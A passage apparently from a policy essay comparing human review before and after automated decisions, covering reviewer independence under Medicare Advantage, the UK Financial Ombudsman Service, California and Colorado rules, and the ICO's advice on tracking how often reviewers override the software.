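This objection applies equally to prior review, so it is not by itself a reason to prefer checking first. Someone who reviews an appeal has the advantage of knowing that the affected person disputes the result, and she may also have new evidence, which California requires her to consider. A reviewer who checks the case before the decision may see only the information the software used.

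But the institution usually chooses and pays the reviewer, and can penalize her for disagreeing. Outside review reduces that pressure. Medicare Advantage patients can reach an independent reviewer, and UK bank and insurance customers can go to the Financial Ombudsman Service. California's appeal exception and Colorado's act require only a review by someone the company designates.

The ICO asks institutions to track how often reviewers change decisions, because frequent changes may mean that the software has a problem. A very low rate may mean either that the software is accurate or that reviewers are agreeing with it out of habit. An institution can tell the difference by adding test cases with known errors to the reviewers' queue and counting how many they correct.
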